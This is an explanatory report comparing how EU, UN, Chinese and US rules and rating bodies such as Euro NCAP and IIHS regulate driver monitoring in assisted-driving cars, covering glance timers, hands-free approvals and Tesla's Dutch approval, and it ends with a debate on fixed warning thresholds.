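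The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/* (2023) count time towards a distraction warning only while the driver looks more than 30 degrees below eye level. By default, the timer does not run while the driver looks at the windscreen, the windows or a 10-degree margin around them, or at anything more than 55 degrees to the side. A screen 75 cm in front of the driver counts only if it is at least 43 cm below the driver's eyes, so someone reading from a tablet mounted high on the dashboard may get no warning.

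Carmakers also choose how long a driver must look at the road to reset the timer, with a minimum of 0.05 seconds. At that minimum, the driver in San Antonio would have reset the timer each time he looked up in the last five seconds. The official spot checks are also easy, because the test driver has no glasses, hat or beard unless the carmaker agrees otherwise.

Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. The car may suspend the warning during partial automation if the assistance system has its own monitoring. The UN limit of 5 seconds then applies instead of the 3.5-second limit. At 130 km/h, a driver supervising the system can travel 54 metres further without a warning than one who is steering.

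### Hands and eyes under UN Regulation 171

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that the EU, the UK and Japan apply. An authority must approve a system under these rules before the maker can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers Level 2 systems, which it calls driver control assistance systems. The older rules required only a check for hands on the wheel, with a first warning after 15 seconds, according to *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group.

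Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, added monitoring of the driver's eyes. A driver who looks away must get a request to look back within 5 seconds and a stronger one 3 seconds later. After another 5 seconds, the car must tell the driver to take control. It must begin a safe stop no later than 10 seconds after the stronger request, so up to 18 seconds can pass after the driver looks away. At 130 km/h, the car covers 650 metres in that time. If the car has to begin a safe stop more than once on a trip, the system must lock the driver out until the car is next started.

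These limits would not have changed much in San Antonio. Ford's alert times already matched them, and its 0.2-second reset is the shortest that Regulation 171 allows. The regulation requires a strategy for repeated short glances, such as a longer look at the road before the timer resets, but it sets no numerical threshold, so an approval authority has to judge whether a maker's strategy is good enough.

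The regulation is stricter than Ford's design on other points. It allows assistance to start only if emergency braking is functional, and it does not let drivers set a default margin above the speed limit.

The original version of Regulation 171 left hands-free driving for later. The next version, the 01 series, became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). It lets a system operate without asking the driver to hold the wheel, but only on motorways. BMW's system has German approval under the regulation and allows hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h (BMW Group, *Smart, Safe, Symbiotic*, 2025).

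UNECE members adopted the 02 series of amendments in June 2026, as UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records. The amendments allow a car to overtake without the driver's approval. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), drivers may take both hands off the wheel on motorways but must hold it on other roads. Countries have six months to object, so the amendments are very unlikely to apply before the end of December. A further proposal would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads without intersections or marked pedestrian crossings.

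At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. According to UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), the chair of the drafting group replied that each version added uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. That reply does not answer the question, because adding uses is safe only if the existing safeguards work. Norway's representative welcomed the improved monitoring but worried that the new freedoms would bring assistance too close to automated driving.

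### How Europe has treated Tesla's system

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, became the first in Europe to approve Tesla's FSD, after 18 months of tests. RDW concluded that proper use of the system makes roads safer. It also stated that the European and US versions are not comparable, but gave no details (CNA's *Tesla's supervised self-driving software gets Dutch okay, first in Europe*). If they are not comparable, Tesla's US safety figures and the American videos of sleeping drivers are weak evidence about the European version.

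ETSC objects that an EU-wide approval would allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on one country's decision (ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026)). Even the 02 series requires hands on the wheel on those roads. EU law has an exemption procedure for technology that the rules do not yet cover. One country can approve the technology, and the member states then vote on whether to accept it throughout the EU. If the vote fails, individual countries can still allow the system, according to TimesLIVE's *Tesla gets Dutch approval for supervised self-driving cars* (2026).

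Outsiders cannot easily check RDW's judgement because Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed (Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). One known weakness was that the approved software could exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, until RDW accepted Tesla's request in November to reduce the margin to 10% (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Where the limit is 100 km/h, the maximum fell from 150 to 110 km/h, which cuts the car's kinetic energy by almost half.

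Member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name fits better with Regulation 171, which bars makers from misleading customers about how automated a system is.

### China's standard

China's industry ministry announced its mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026, on 2 July 2026. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) lists three types of system that the standard covers: basic single-lane, basic multi-lane and navigation-assisted. The standard also has rules on data recording, instructions and user training.

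The version of China's level-2 driver assistance standard submitted for approval makes driver monitoring a central requirement. While the system is on, the car must continuously monitor both the driver's hands and eyes and issue graded warnings within set times, according to Gasgoo. The ministry began work on the standard in 2024, before the fatal Xiaomi crash. It also wanted to stop advertising claims such as "zero takeover", which can make drivers less vigilant (China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*).

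### What earns a good rating

Driver monitoring accounts for 25 of the 30 points in Euro NCAP's driver engagement assessment for 2026. Of those 25 points, 15 are for detecting distraction and phone use, and 10 are for sleepiness, other impairment and unresponsive drivers. The system must be on at the start of every trip, and a single push of a button must not switch it off.

Euro NCAP also expects the car to act sooner than the UN rule does when a driver does not react. It counts a driver as unresponsive if their eyes do not return to the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning, which can be about 7 seconds after they looked away. To earn full points, the car must then slow to a safe stop or to less than 10 km/h.

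Distraction warnings earn at most half of the points for distraction. To earn the rest, the car's collision warning or emergency braking must react at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted. At 50 km/h, a car travels 2.8 metres in 0.2 seconds. For glances at the mirrors or instruments, all the points come from this earlier reaction, so a carmaker can earn them without a distraction warning.

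IIHS rates only partial automation. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a good rating requires the driver's eyes to be on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to take it. IIHS also requires fast, escalating alerts, a lockout for drivers who ignore them, and emergency braking that stays enabled. The driver must start or confirm every lane change, so a car that changes lanes without this input, as the UN's 02 series allows, would lose credit.

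In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in driver assistance systems, and it rated none of the 14 systems good. It rated Lexus's Teammate acceptable, GM's Super Cruise and one of Nissan's systems marginal, and the other 11 poor, including BlueCruise, Autopilot and FSD. The ratings do not measure crashes, and carmakers have changed much of the software since.

### No federal standard in the US

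US carmakers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and none of those standards, including the upcoming one on automatic emergency braking, covers driver monitoring. NHTSA can still treat a weak system as a defect, as it did before the 2023 Autopilot recall, but only once the cars are on the road.

In 2020 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA work with SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. It also recommended that NHTSA then require carmakers to meet those standards. NHTSA had still set no such requirement by 2026, but the NTSB classified its action as acceptable, closed both recommendations and replaced them with a more specific one.

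In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring that can do the following:

- warn about short glances that add up over time
- distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in the same line of sight
- give alerts of more than one kind, at intervals that keep the eyes off the road as briefly as possible

The phone requirement, which comes from the Philadelphia crash, goes further than the European rules. The EU timer does not cover the windscreen area, and the original Regulation 171 counts looking towards the road as attention. Even Euro NCAP's advanced phone test excludes a phone held in the centre of the driver's view.

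The NTSB made the same three requests of Ford. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on while BlueCruise is in use and to cap how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. These recommendations cover only new vehicles, so Ford could follow them all without changing the cars already on the road. In its letters, the NTSB asked for replies within 90 days, by 13 July 2026.

In its 2021 infrastructure law, Congress ordered research on driver monitoring but left the Department of Transportation to decide whether to issue a rule. The law also ordered a standard for technology that prevents drunk driving, and that technology could use the same cameras as driver monitoring. NHTSA asked for public comments on the standard in January 2024, but the NTSB was still calling for a requirement in 2026.

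### Should the law fix the seconds?

The argument for uniform minimum rules is that the market rewards carmakers for weak driver monitoring. Buyers notice annoying alerts on a test drive but rarely notice when an alert is missing, and the people in a stopped car ahead have no say in which system the buyer chooses. A minimum standard keeps a careful carmaker from losing customers to a more permissive one. Drivers who borrow or rent cars would also get similar alerts in each.

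Critics argue that fixed thresholds can keep a poor design in use. Europe's older hands-only check is an example. ETSC's *Car industry piling on the pressure* reports that industry groups wanted to keep it for systems like those already on the road. The rules allowed makers to add a camera but gave them little reason to. The UN limits are also maximum delays, so makers are free to warn sooner, but there is a risk that the maximum could become the norm.

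Strict limits can also reduce the share of dangerous glances caught if drivers switch the system off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict warning catches 60% of dangerous glances but 30% of drivers disable it, while a milder one catches 45% and 4% disable it. Across all drivers, the strict warning then catches 42% and the milder one 43%.

This objection is strongest against the EU's general warning, which drivers can turn off. It is weaker for partial automation, because under Regulation 171 assistance cannot start unless the car can monitor the driver. Someone who finds the alerts unbearable would have to drive without assistance, which is less convenient but not clearly less safe.

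Regulators and rating bodies can leave room for better designs by specifying the result a system must achieve instead of a fixed time limit. Euro NCAP does this for short glances by letting manufacturers propose an alternative to the 10-second rule. Regulation 171 requires a strategy without specifying a number. The effectiveness of such flexible requirements depends on how strictly the assessor applies them, which outsiders cannot judge if the test results stay confidential.
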